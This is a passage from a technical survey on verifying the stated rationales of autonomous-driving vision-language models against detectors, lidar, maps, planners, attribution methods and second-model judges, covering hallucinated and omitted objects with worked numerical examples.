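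In driving, checking an object's class but not its state can miss many errors. The traffic light existed in the simulated scenes of Nguyen and colleagues at Uber, so a class check would have passed any mention of it. Within 10 m of a red light, about 39% of ORION's rationales mentioned the light without getting its colour right, as did 21% of Alpamayo-R1's and 11% of Alpamayo 1.5's. These figures are the study's mention rates multiplied by its colour error rates.

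### Extracting the claims

The simplest way to find claims is to search the text for keywords, as Mayumu and colleagues did. A keyword search is fast and gives the same result every time, but it cannot distinguish an assertion from a denial. On an empty simulated road, ORION wrote that there were "no visible pedestrians or vehicles, except for one car ahead". A search for "pedestrian" would match this sentence, and the checker would then look for a pedestrian even though ORION had written that none were visible. The same problem is known in image captioning, where it gave the paper *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026) its title.

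Keyword searches also don't record which property belongs to which object. The keywords in "Follow the white car past the stopped truck" include "car", "truck" and "stopped", but a list of them does not show whether the car or the truck has stopped.

A language model can instead rewrite the rationale as separate statements. *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs* (2025) calls these statements probes. For example, a sentence about a handbag visible in the scene yields the probe "There is a handbag", which a verifier can test separately.

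*VLADriveBench* provides the best evidence on how accurately language models read driving rationales. It had GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro 2.5 label rationales by vote, and compared the results with a person's labels on 200 of them. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.949 for the stated action, 0.968 for hallucination, 0.969 for whether the text mentioned the hazard, and 1.000 for the colour of the light. The remaining disagreements concerned edge cases, such as whether a vague reference counts as a mention.

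These figures measure how well the models read the rationales, not how well they perceive a scene, because the models were given the hazard's identity and location. The task was also easier than full claim extraction because each scene had only one hazard. On a street with six vehicles, the extractor has to work out which one "the slower car" refers to, which the 200 rationales do not test.

Some checks compare whole texts instead of extracting individual claims. *RoadscapesQA* (2026), a set of questions about Indian roads, converts a model's description and a reference description into numerical vectors and flags the description if the vectors are too dissimilar. This method seems poorly suited to rationales. "Slow down for the red light" and "slow down for the green light" differ by one word, so their vectors are probably close. A low similarity score also does not show an engineer which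 claim was wrong.

### Matching a claim to a measurement

The claim and the measurement have to refer to the same moment. Mayumu and colleagues accept object labels from up to half a second before or after the prediction. At 15 m/s the car covers 7.5 m in half a second, so a parked vehicle 25 m ahead could appear anywhere between 17.5 and 32.5 m. The checker can remove most of this error by shifting each position to the time of the model's last image, using the speeds of the car and the object. That correction doesn't work for a traffic light, which changes colour in an instant, so the classifier needs the same image that the driving model used.

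The rationale's claims and the perception system's measurements must also use the same coordinate system. Models trained on 2D images often misjudge distance and orientation (*VERDI*, 2025), so claims about position need to be checked against depth measurements from lidar or a similar source.

Checking claims about lanes also requires the shape of the road. Mayumu and colleagues' zone for lead vehicles extends 4 m to either side of the car's straight-ahead axis. On a curve of radius $R$, the lane shifts sideways from that axis by about $d^2/2R$ at a distance $d$. If the radius is 200 m, the shift reaches 4 m at a distance of 40 m, so a lead vehicle further ahead falls outside the zone. On a straight road, the zone overlaps with their zone for adjacent vehicles, which starts at 2 m, so one car 3 m to the side could confirm both "the lead vehicle" and "the vehicle in the next lane". Measuring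 sideways distance from the mapped centre line, with a tolerance of about half a lane, would solve both problems.

Other checks ignore position entirely. Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, asked three general models to list the road users and traffic lights in 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They merged synonyms and compared each list $L$ with a list $G$ made by people, counting the errors as

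$$H = |L \setminus G| + |G \setminus L| .$$

The first term counts invented objects and the second counts overlooked ones. GPT-4o invented 154 objects and overlooked 2,123, while the open model LLaVA invented 1,418 and overlooked 2,862. All three models are now old, but the method is still useful for comparing models before deployment. However, errors can cancel out. If a model invents a car on the left and overlooks one on the right, the number of cars is still correct and the comparison shows no error.

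### Why two verdicts are not enough

Suppose a rationale mentions a cyclist 50 m ahead and the detector finds none. It is tempting to call the claim contradicted. But assume that 95% of the model's claims about cyclists are true and that the detector misses 10% of real cyclists at this distance. If the detector never invents a cyclist and its misses are independent of the model's errors, the probability that the cyclist is there is

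$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.66 .$$

The claim is still more likely to be true than false. At 15 m, where the detector might miss only 0.5% of cyclists, the same calculation gives a 9% probability that the claim is true. A missing detection is therefore good evidence against a nearby cyclist but weak evidence against a distant one, so the verdict for a distant cyclist should be "not checkable". Glare that affects both systems would break the independence assumption and weaken the evidence further. A lidar scan that shows empty road where the cyclist should be is better evidence than a missing detection.

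The third verdict, "not checkable", also covers claims that can never be checked against a given source. Mayumu and colleagues had no labels for traffic lights, so this is the only defensible verdict when a rationale in their study mentions one. Counting the light as invented would treat a gap in the labels as an error by the driving model.

Human annotation can also blur the distinction between false and unsupported claims. Yu and colleagues counted the two together, but an engineer would want to separate them because a false claim points to a perception error, while an unsupported one may be a correct guess.

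*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) separates what is true in a scene from what the available images can justify. For each question, it lists the evidence that an answer requires, such as views of the same vehicle at two moments for a question about its motion. It labels each item as supported, partially available, ambiguous or unavailable, and treats the evidence as sufficient only if every required item is supported. The same rule works for a rationale, since accepting it requires support for every claim that matters, although one contradicted claim is enough to reject it.

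Each question appears twice in the DriveAnswer benchmark, once with sufficient images and once with crucial evidence removed. The true answer stays the same, but the model should abstain when the evidence is missing. The best model without special training answered 67.31% of the questions correctly when the evidence was sufficient, but it answered correctly, abstained correctly and located all the required evidence for only 21.55% of the pairs. Training on such pairs raised Gemma-4-12B to 63.29% on this measure. It seems unwise to rely on a general vision-language model to recognise when a claim can't be checked. The checker should use explicit rules about range, visibility and class lists instead.

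### What each source can settle

| Source | Can settle | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with a fixed class list | Common road users at moderate distances | Anything not on the list |
| Open-vocabulary detector | Rare objects, searched for by name | Whether a weak match is real |
| Tracker | Speed and direction | What a road user will do next |
| Lidar | Presence, size, distance, empty space | Colour, writing on signs |
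| Radar | Closing speed, even in fog | Exact shape and class |
| Map | Lanes, permanent signs, which light controls which lane | Roadworks, or anything that moves or changes |
| Traffic-light classifier | Colour | Which lane the light controls |

The driving model in *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) uses a fixed list of objects: cars, vans, trucks, bicycles, pedestrians, traffic cones and traffic signs within 40 m. It converts its detectors' output into short template sentences, such as "car 12 m ahead, in lane, stationary". A detector with this list could not have contradicted the imaginary animals in Alpamayo 1.5's rationales, because it has no class for animals and gives the same output whether or not there is a dog on the road.

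An open-vocabulary detector accepts any word as a query, so a checker can search for "dog" or "speed bump". *Semantic-Drive* (2025), which searches archives for rare driving scenes, uses one such detector, YOLOE, to list the objects in each image. This step is designed for high recall, which usually brings more false detections. Several vision-language models therefore compare the list with the image, using the detector's confidence to weigh conflicting evidence. A rationale check needs similar caution, because a detector searching for a dog may label a bag of rubbish as one.

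Cameras and lidar are useful together because they fail in different ways. A life-size person printed on the side of a bus may produce a false camera detection, but lidar measures a flat panel. *AutoAgent0* (2026) uses disagreements between the two to remove false detections and recover missed objects before it verifies a planned trajectory. The same step would help in checking a rationale, since any error in the evidence can produce a wrong verdict on it.

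Maps can help check some of the claims that Alpamayo 1.5 gets wrong most often. In Yu and colleagues' sample, only 11 of the 25 rationales that cited the route were reliable, as were only 44 of the 82 that cited lanes or lane markings. A map can show whether the right-hand lane leads to the exit and which traffic light applies to the car. A classifier may correctly report a red light that controls only the left-turn lane, so Zhang and colleagues' templates state whether the light affects the car.

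When a claim fails, it helps to know what the model mistook for the object. *R-CoV* (2026) checks this in general images by drawing a box around each named object and describing the region inside. In one example, the "chair" was a bench. If a "pedestrian" turns out to be a signpost, an engineer knows what kind of training data to collect.

### Checking relations with scene graphs

Some claims, such as "the car in the next lane is slower than the lead vehicle", combine several measurements. A scene graph stores these measurements in one structure. Each object is a node with attributes such as speed, and each relation, such as "is in this lane", is an edge between nodes.

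Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025), in *Abstract Scene Graphs*, use such graphs to monitor automated driving. An engineer draws the required situation as a small graph $G_A$ with a set of conditions $D$. In their example, the car must start braking once it is at most 20 m from an obstacle with a velocity of zero. The monitor builds a larger graph $G_C$ from the sensor data and searches it for a part $G'$ with the same types of node and edge. The scene satisfies the property if

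$$\exists\, G' \subseteq G_C :\ G' \cong G_A \quad\text{and the attributes of } G' \text{ satisfy } D .$$

In this design, an engineer writes the property in advance. To check rationales, the extraction step would have to generate a new property for each one. For example, "Slow down for the lead vehicle" would become a graph with two vehicles in the same lane, one ahead of the other. Saxena and colleagues also describe two earlier approaches, Scene Graph Language and SCENE-FLOW, in which engineers write properties as text queries. They consider writing queries by hand a drawback because it requires expertise and is prone to error, but text queries would probably be easier for a language model to produce than drawings.

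The published algorithm would need changes before it could judge rationales. It returns only true or false, and it returns false when it finds no matching part of the graph, so a claim about a vehicle that the detector missed would look contradicted. It also assumes at most one match. If two vehicles are ahead in the same lane, at 15 m and 45 m, the search may return the further one and wrongly reject the claim that a vehicle is within 20 m. A condition such as "velocity equals zero" is also too strict for real measurements, because a tracker may assign a parked car a speed of 0.1 m/s.

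According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the designer of such a monitor must specify which variables are observable, how much history to keep, how to represent uncertainty, and under what conditions the monitor can soundly detect a violation. The last item amounts to a rule for when a check may return "contradicted".

### How many false claims do these checks catch?

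Several recent driving systems have most of the necessary parts but use them for other purposes. *Commit2Drive* adds facts from the detector to the prompt before the model chooses an action. This may prevent some false statements, but it does not test the finished rationale. The facts also come from the driving model's own perception, so an object that perception misses may be absent from both the rationale and the evidence. *AutoAgent0* checks trajectories, while *Semantic-Drive* uses language models to check a detector.

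The comparison by Mayumu and colleagues comes closer to testing text against perception, though it used labels computed after the drive. They do not report how many of the 25 flagged objects were actually invented or how many invented objects the check missed, so its precision and recall are unknown. Measuring them would require people to judge every claim in a sample, including those the check accepted.

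Some checks without independent perception do come with such figures. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had LLaVA describe each image five times, and GPT-4o tested whether the first description agreed with the others. They report a precision of 91.94% and a recall of 8.26%, but these figures measure how well the check finds correct descriptions. When they are recalculated for finding wrong descriptions, recall is 98% and precision is only 33%. The check flagged 938 of the 1,000 descriptions. Since 31% of all the descriptions counted as wrong, flagging them at random would have been nearly as precise.

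Even that result is uncertain. In the same paper's comparison with human labels, 92.2% of LLaVA's descriptions contained an error, so the two experiments cannot have used the same definition of an error. If the stricter definition applied to the same descriptions, at least 860 of the 938 alarms would be correct, a precision above 90%. Any detection rate for a rationale check should be reported with the definition of an error it used.

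*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ranks captions from several models by how well they agree. On nuScenes, the method picked a hallucination-free caption 87% of the time. This helps in choosing between captions, but a driving model produces one rationale for one planned trajectory, and the checker has to decide whether that rationale is true. Agreement between models also doesn't reveal an error they all make.

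### Claims that resist checking

The claim "there is a safe gap" includes both a distance and a judgement about whether that distance is enough. Suppose a car is about to change lanes, and a vehicle in the target lane is 18 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. The gap would pass the test in one of Saxena and colleagues' examples, about leaving a parking space, which requires at least 15 m to the next vehicle from behind. *VLADriveBench* has labelling rules that treat a gap to a lead vehicle as closing if the time to collision is 2 seconds or less. Here it is 1.8 seconds, so the gap would fail by that standard. Neither rule was meant for lane changes, but they show that the checker needs an explicit threshold to give a verdict. It also needs a sensor with a clear view to the rear.

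Right of way depends on traffic rules and on how vehicles moved earlier, as well as on their current positions. At a four-way stop, a single image may show every car but not which one arrived first. A map and a tracker with enough memory can settle some of these cases, but the right of way inferred from the map will be wrong if another driver waves the autonomous car through.

Intent is harder to check because no sensor can measure whether a pedestrian "is about to cross". A tracker can show that the pedestrian is walking towards the kerb, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it. An engineer reviewing the recording can see whether the pedestrian crossed, but even that is not decisive, because someone who meant to cross may have stopped when they saw the car.

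Developers could make rationales easier to check by training models to include measurable facts. If a model said "change lanes because the next vehicle is 40 m behind and not closing" instead of "change lanes because there is a safe gap", a checker could test the distance and the closing speed. ORION already includes coordinates in its answers, so one lidar reading at the stated position would usually be enough to catch its recurring phantom car, which it always places 30 m straight ahead.

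## How can a checker find what a rationale leaves out?

Checking each object that a rationale mentions can reveal invented objects but not omitted ones. In the running example, a checker can test every claim in "slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light" and still miss the pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

A checker needs a list of what the rationale should have mentioned. A busy street scene easily contains a dozen road users and traffic lights, while a one-sentence rationale names one or two. Most omissions are therefore correct, and flagging every unmentioned object would not help. Comparing the rationale with a list is easy. The grader in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) receives only the text and some numbered criteria, not the images, and marks each criterion as present or not.

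Writing the list is the hard part. The annotation scheme of *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, includes only objects and conditions that directly constrain the manoeuvre. This rule is sensible for an annotator, but a program needs a criterion it can calculate.

### Distance, conflict and effect on the decision

To compare three possible rules, suppose the pedestrian is 40 m ahead and 2 m to the side of the strip of road the car will cover, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. The car is travelling at 15 m/s, and the lead vehicle is 25 m ahead at 12 m/s. A parked car is 20 m ahead in the next lane.

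The simplest rule uses distance. The pedestrian zone of Mayumu and colleagues, 30 m lengthwise and 15 m sideways, would wrongly include the parked car and exclude the pedestrian. A longer zone limited to the self-driving car's lane would correctly exclude the parked car, but also anyone only just leaving the kerb.

A better rule is to count an object only if the car is predicted to collide with it soon. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. It is 2.7 seconds for the pedestrian and 8.3 seconds for the lead vehicle, and the parked car is never in the way. With a threshold of 4 seconds, only the pedestrian counts. This rule correctly excludes the parked car but often misses vehicles the car is following. A lead vehicle 5 m ahead at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, yet it limits what the car can do. Traffic lights also need a special rule,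 such as treating the stop line at a red light as a stationary obstacle.

The result of the conflict rule also depends on which trajectory the checker tests. The pedestrian will be in the car's path from about 1.4 to 2.9 seconds from now. At a steady 15 m/s, the car arrives after 2.7 seconds and hits them. On the planned trajectory, which brakes at 1.5 m/s², it arrives after 3.2 seconds and misses them. A checker that tests the planned trajectory would find no conflict and accept the omission, even if the car was braking because of the pedestrian. The checker should instead test what would happen if the car held its speed.

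Under the third rule, decision relevance, an object matters if its presence changes the manoeuvre. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, measure this by planning a trajectory on an empty road, planning again with one object added, and taking the ADE between the two trajectories. They tested the method at a simulated junction with Autoware, an open-source driving system. For a car crossing at 50 km/h, the ADE was 6.1 m when another vehicle turned across its path and zero when the other vehicle stopped to give way.

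Lusvarghi and colleagues show that removing objects one at a time from the full scene can miss some that matter. Suppose a car waiting to turn left must give way to two approaching vehicles. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still blocks the turn, so both look irrelevant. Adding each one separately to an empty road shows that both matter.

Adding objects one at a time fails in the opposite case, when they matter only together. If the lead vehicle had broken down, the parked car in the next lane would stop the self-driving car from going round it. Adding the parked car alone to an empty road would have no effect, but removing it from the full scene would change the manoeuvre, so it makes sense to run both tests.

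Lusvarghi and colleagues also argue that their measure is more accurate than human judgement, because annotators in an earlier study had marked a yielding vehicle like the one in their scenario as relevant. But the simulator gave their planner each vehicle's true future path, including the fact that this one would stop. Nobody at a real junction has that information, so the annotators' caution seems reasonable.

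| Object | Within 30 m by 15 m | Collision within 4 s at current speed | Changes the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping off the kerb | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lead vehicle | Yes | No | Depends on the planner |
| Parked car in the next lane | Yes | No | Only if the car wants that lane |

Decision relevance gives the best answers here, but those answers depend on the planner. A planner that keeps a two-second gap would slow for the lead vehicle, while one that reacts only to closing speed would hardly respond. Using the driving model itself as the planner causes a bigger problem. If the model ignores the pedestrian, it will plan the same trajectory with or without them, so the checker will count the pedestrian as irrelevant. The checker can use a separate planner to find what should have affected the decision, and test the driving model to find what actually affected it.

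### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

All of these rules apply to objects that a detector has already found. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, work out where an undetected object would matter, with the aim of saving computation. A detector first processes a small version of the camera image, 320 pixels on its long side, in which distant objects are easy to miss. The method then picks which regions to process again at the scale of a 960-pixel image.

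Their main planner is a simple braking controller. For each object within 1.2 m of the centre of the car's path and up to 80 m ahead, it calculates the deceleration needed to stop before reaching the object. If the largest value is below 1.0 m/s², the car keeps going. If that value is at least 1.0 m/s² but below 3.5 m/s², the car decelerates, and if it is 3.5 m/s² or more, the car brakes hard.

The method places a hypothetical vehicle at each point of a grid on the road and checks whether the action would change. If $S$ is the set of detected objects, $\pi(S)$ the resulting action and $o_x$ a hypothetical object in state $x$, the points where the action changes form the decision-sensitivity field:

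$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\} .$$

Stopping for a stationary object at distance $r$ takes a deceleration of about $v^2/2r$. At 15 m/s, this deceleration is above 1.0 m/s² everywhere within the 80 m limit, so the field covers the whole corridor while the controller is keeping its speed. If the controller is already decelerating, only an object that requires hard braking would change the action, and the field shrinks to about 32 m. During hard braking, the field is empty because no stronger action exists.

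The current action may also be based on a false detection, which cannot be found from the field. The method therefore collects a second set, called the support. For this controller, the support contains every detection that would justify the current braking on its own. The method reruns the detector on the image regions that cover the field and the support, updates the action, and repeats until there are no new regions to check, which rarely takes more than two rounds.

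Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for planners of this kind, the final action is the same as if the whole frame had been processed at the higher resolution. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a crop as in the full frame, and that the crops cover every object in the field. Real images meet these conditions only approximately, but the actions still agreed on 98.7% of frames from nuScenes and 98.2% from Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded drives. The method used about a quarter of the pixels. Most frames need no braking, which inflates the agreement rates, and the first pass alone agreed on 92.7% of frames from nuScenes and 85.3% from Argoverse 2.

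The harder test is how many objects the method recovers when the first pass has missed something that required braking:

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects that required braking | 270 | 713 |
| Found by the full method | 41.5% | 51.1% |
| Found without the field | 20.7% | 27.8% |
| Found by processing the whole frame at 960 pixels | 43.3% | 55.5% |
| Missed pedestrians and cyclists found by the full method | 39.1% | 44.5% |

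The field roughly doubles the number of recovered objects. In one Argoverse 2 frame it pointed to a pedestrian crossing 37 m ahead, and in a nuScenes frame it covered a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot. But about half of the missed objects were still missed, mostly because the detector did not find them at the higher resolution either.

The second look also reduces needless braking. After the first pass, the scene justified only 31% of braking episodes on nuScenes and 29% on Argoverse 2. The full method raised these figures to 71% and 77%. Better estimates of distance and closing speed account for much of the gain, since they alone raised the figures to 53% and 63% without extra pixels. In one case, the first pass drew a single oversized box around several distant vehicles, and the controller braked hard for it. The second look separated the vehicles, which removed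 the reason to brake. Needless braking was also less frequent with the full method than with whole-frame processing at 960 pixels, but on Argoverse 2 the full method caught only 77.9% of the episodes that required braking, against 82.1% for whole-frame processing.

### What a text check can borrow

Planner probing repairs perception, and none of the planners in the study writes a rationale, so the results do not show how many omissions a text check would catch. A text check could still use both sets, the support and the field. The support lists objects that would each be enough to justify the current action, so a rationale for slowing down should name at least one of them. The field shows which parts of the road a checker should inspect before accepting that nothing else mattered.

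In the running example, the light is green, and matching the lead vehicle's speed requires braking at only $3^2/(2 \times 25) = 0.18$ m/s². A pedestrian in the car's path 40 m ahead would require braking at 2.8 m/s². The support would then contain only the pedestrian, whom the rationale leaves out. The parked car is outside the corridor, so the rationale would not have to mention it to pass the check.

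But this works only once the pedestrian is in the corridor. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb is still about 3 m from the centre of the car's path, and the controller does not predict movement. By the time they come within 1.2 m of the centre, a car that has held its speed will be 21 m away and need to brake at 5.4 m/s². A text check therefore needs a planner that predicts where people are going. Pham Cong and colleagues tried a more elaborate planner, PDM-Closed, which they probed as a black box. The method picked a trajectory within 0.5 m of the reference in 97.2% of scenes, but it needed two thirds of the reference's pixels, and the proof does not cover this planner.

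Probing a driving VLA model is harder because its input is images rather than a list of objects. For each hypothetical pedestrian, a checker has to draw the person into every camera view at every moment of the recent history, then rerun the whole model.

### Which objects influenced the model?

Object-level attribution estimates how much each object in the image affected the output. A checker could then list the influential objects that are missing from the rationale.

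Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, proposed a method that needs no access to the model's internals. PixelSHAP detects and outlines the objects, hides different combinations of them, and runs the model on each altered image. The score $v(S)$ is the similarity between the original text and the text the model produces when only the objects in $S$ are visible. With $n$ objects, the influence of object $i$ is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

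$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] .$$

An object's Shapley value is the average change from revealing it, over all the orders in which the objects could be revealed. This solves the problem of the two vehicles at the junction. Suppose a model outputs "slow down" whenever the lead vehicle or the pedestrian is visible, and "carry on" when neither is. Hiding only one of them doesn't change the output. If $v$ is 1 for "slow down" and 0 for "carry on", each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, because each changes the text only when it is revealed first. An exact calculation would require all $2^n$ combinations of objects, so PixelSHAP samples some of them.

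How an object is hidden matters, because blacking out its exact outline leaves a silhouette that the model may still recognise, while a plain rectangle can also cover neighbouring objects. PixelSHAP hides everything in the rectangle and then restores any neighbouring objects inside it.

Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP on 250 traffic images in *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025). Annotators picked an object in each image and wrote a question that required attention to it. For GPT-4o, PixelSHAP ranked the chosen object first in 63.8% of cases and in the top three in 86.2%. Choosing the largest object was right 38.4% of the time. These figures depend on the model as well as the method, because if the model relied on the wrong car, a correct attribution would point to that car and count as an error.

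PixelSHAP takes 35 to 65 seconds per image and does worse with more than 15 objects, so it suits engineers reviewing recordings. A more basic limitation is that it measures each object's influence on the text, so if the pedestrian changes only the trajectory, their score will be close to zero.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, instead tested how much each object influenced the trajectory. They used image-editing software to erase one object at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes and measured how far Alpamayo 1's average trajectory moved. Erasing buses had the largest effect, with a mean shift of 0.66 m, followed by fire hydrants (0.54 m), trucks (0.51 m), traffic lights (0.48 m) and people (0.46 m). Erasing recognisably red lights shifted the trajectory by 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for green ones, which suggests that the method detects real influence on the trajectory.

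It is much less reliable for individual objects. Panda and colleagues ran the experiment with three random seeds, and only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. With about 14 objects per scene, a top-three object would stay there by chance about a fifth of the time from one run to the next. The most influential object in one scene was a tennis racket, and in another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the scene as a whole. They may be right, but they do not report how far the average trajectory moves when the image stays the same, so some of the strange rankings could be noise. The model also worked under unusual conditions, with one still image and every camera except the front one blanked out.

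Panda and colleagues removed objects one at a time, so if two objects each gave the model a reason to stop, removing either one may not change its trajectory. They also did not compare their rankings with the model's rationales. A better list of unmentioned influences would combine the two methods by computing Shapley values with trajectory shifts as the score. It would also include repeated runs on unaltered images to show how large a shift must be to be meaningful. Producing such a list from attention weights would take less computation, but *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) disputes that these weights show what caused the driving, and uses object removal in a simulator as the reference.

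### Not seen, judged irrelevant or not mentioned

When a relevant object is missing from a rationale, the model may have failed to detect it, detected it and treated it as unimportant, or reacted to it without saying so. These cases need different fixes, and existing labels do not always separate them. For example, the error scheme in *Drive-P2D* (2026) distinguishes omission from hallucination but uses one label for safety-critical cues that the model "overlooks or misjudges".

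Inserting a clearly relevant object makes the cases easier to tell apart. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) drew pedestrians and stationary cars into recorded scenes, at points the ego vehicle would reach within two seconds. The inserted objects were visible enough for an ordinary detector to find them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. When a pedestrian was in the way, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 nearly always changed their text to describe slowing or stopping for that pedestrian. The models therefore rarely failed to detect the pedestrian, even though most of their trajectories did not brake hard enough.

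The inserted cars led to a different error. Alpamayo 1.5 described them as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it would keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. It had evidently detected the car but misjudged its motion. An omission check that looks only for the word "vehicle" would pass this rationale, so the check must also require "stopped".

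AutoVLA, another model in the study, illustrates the third case. It produced the same generic text for every scene, so the text never mentioned any reaction to an inserted object. The model did react, but weakly. With a stationary car two seconds ahead, the share of safe trajectories rose by 3.3 percentage points compared with the plans for the unedited scenes.

To find out why the rationale in the running example omits the pedestrian, an engineer can erase the pedestrian from the images and run the model several times. If the car now brakes less, the model was reacting to the pedestrian even though the rationale left them out. If nothing changes, the lead vehicle may be masking the pedestrian's effect, so the engineer should erase that too and compare the results with and without the pedestrian. If there is still no difference, the model either did not detect the pedestrian or treated them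 as irrelevant. Moving the pedestrian into the middle of the lane, at the same distance, helps to show which. If the rationale then mentions them, the model can evidently detect a person of that size, so it probably misjudged the pedestrian's relevance in the original scene. Asking the model whether anyone is at the kerb is quicker but less reliable, because the question may prompt it to look for someone it would have missed while driving.

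If the model did not detect the pedestrian, it needs better perception, such as a second pass at higher resolution or more training images of distant people. If it detected the pedestrian but misjudged them, it needs training examples in which someone at the kerb is a reason to slow down. If the object is irrelevant, like the parked car, nothing needs fixing. If the car reacted to something the rationale omits, its driving may be fine, but the rationale needs correcting, because an accident investigator who relied on it would look for the cause in the wrong place.

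There is no time to run these experiments while the car is moving. A live check can establish that an independent planner would slow for the pedestrian and that the rationale does not mention the pedestrian. It can also compare the planned braking of 1.5 m/s² with the 2.8 m/s² needed to stop before reaching the pedestrian. These checks can show that something was omitted and how urgent the omission is, but not what caused it.

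## Can a second vision-language model judge the rationale?

Detectors, trackers and maps can each check only certain kinds of claim, and an engineer has to write the rules that connect their outputs to the text. A second vision-language model, which researchers call a judge or critic, could replace much of this work. It receives the camera images and the rationale, and answers a fixed list of questions about how well the rationale matches the images.

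The judge should not know which manoeuvre was right. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* provides indirect evidence for this, from an experiment on writing rationales rather than judging them. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote two rationales for each of 100 difficult scenes, one using only the images and the state of the car, and the other also using the recorded future trajectory. Two people rated all 200 texts without knowing which were which, and found severe hallucinations in 50% of those written with the trajectory and 29% of those written without it. One text cited a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. A judge that knows the car turned could make the same mistake and accept the sign because it explains the turn.

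### Four questions about the text

The judge in *Deferred Exposure* receives twelve frames from three cameras, the car's state and one rationale. For each of four questions, it must first state a short finding about the images or the text, then apply a fixed rule to that finding to get a yes or no. The table applies the questions to the running example, in which the light is green and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb.

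| Question | Finding that earns a "yes" | "Slow down for the lead vehicle and the red light" | "Slow down for the lead vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Every cited object is clearly visible | Yes | Yes |
| No hallucination | No claim contradicts the images or is invented | No | Yes |
| Specificity | The text names at least one concrete visible cue | Yes | Yes |
| Coherence | No two statements are incompatible | Yes | Yes |

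The prompt handles the misread light well. But none of the four questions covers omissions, so the second rationale gets full marks even though it doesn't mention the pedestrian.

The judge outputs a finding before its verdict, which is meant to stop fluent writing from swaying the verdict. This is a good idea, but the finding is only a tag, such as "some of the cited objects are visible". It does not identify which objects, so a reviewer cannot check the observation behind the verdict. A finding such as "traffic light, centre of the front camera, green" would be much more useful.

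The same paper has another judge that can penalise omissions. A vision-language model views each scene in advance and writes six to ten criteria, each linking a visible fact to its consequence for driving. One criterion could require the rationale to mention the pedestrian. A text-only grader then applies the criteria, so it cannot reject an invented cyclist unless a criterion happens to cover it. If the model that writes the criteria misses the pedestrian, the grader will not penalise a rationale that does the same. Using both judges together would cover more errors, but the paper treats them as alternatives.

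### How closely does the judge agree with people?

To validate the four-question judge, two annotators scored 200 randomly chosen texts on the same four qualities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.067 on average, and the rank correlation was 0.78.

This is good agreement, but the paper compares only the combined scores, so we don't know what share of hallucinations the judge catches, which matters most. Each text also had only one human rater, so we can't tell how much raters would disagree. And the sample mixed texts from models with average scores between about 0.43 and 0.93, so a judge that could only tell the strong models from the weak ones would still show a substantial correlation.

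The main experiment used the judges to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a mid-sized model, to reason about a scene and then pick the recorded trajectory from six candidates. Without this training, it chose correctly 28.1% of the time when it saw the candidates from the start and 56.6% when it saw them only after reasoning. The rows below all use the second arrangement.

| Training | Correct choices | Score from the four-question judge |
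|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0.431 |
| Reward for correct choices | 76.4% | 0.442 |
| Same, plus the four-question judge | 75.2% | 0.580 |
| Same, plus the scene-specific criteria | 77.9% | 0.658 |
| Imitation of Qwen3.5-397B | 84.1% | 0.934 |

Rewarding correct choices alone made the model much better at choosing and hardly changed the quality of its text. Adding the four-question judge improved the text but not the choices. Surprisingly, the scene-specific criteria raised the four-question score more than training on those four questions did. Scoring with the scene-specific criteria also took only about 4 seconds per training step instead of 157, because the grader had no images to process.

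The score in the last row is suspect because the student model was trained to imitate Qwen3.5-397B, which also judged the result. A score of 0.934 means the judge found an average of 0.26 failures per text across all four questions. Yet when the same large model wrote texts without seeing the trajectory, people found severe hallucinations, just one type of failure, in 29% of them. The figures are not strictly comparable because the scenes and settings differed, but they suggest that the judge is lenient with text resembling its own.

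### Does the judge look at the images?

A vision-language model can give a sensible answer about driving without using the images. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models with normal images, fifteen kinds of degraded image and entirely black images. On three-option multiple-choice questions about what other road users were doing, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with normal images and 59.5% with black ones, while random guessing would give about 33%. On open questions about prediction and planning, it kept about 95% of its score without any images.

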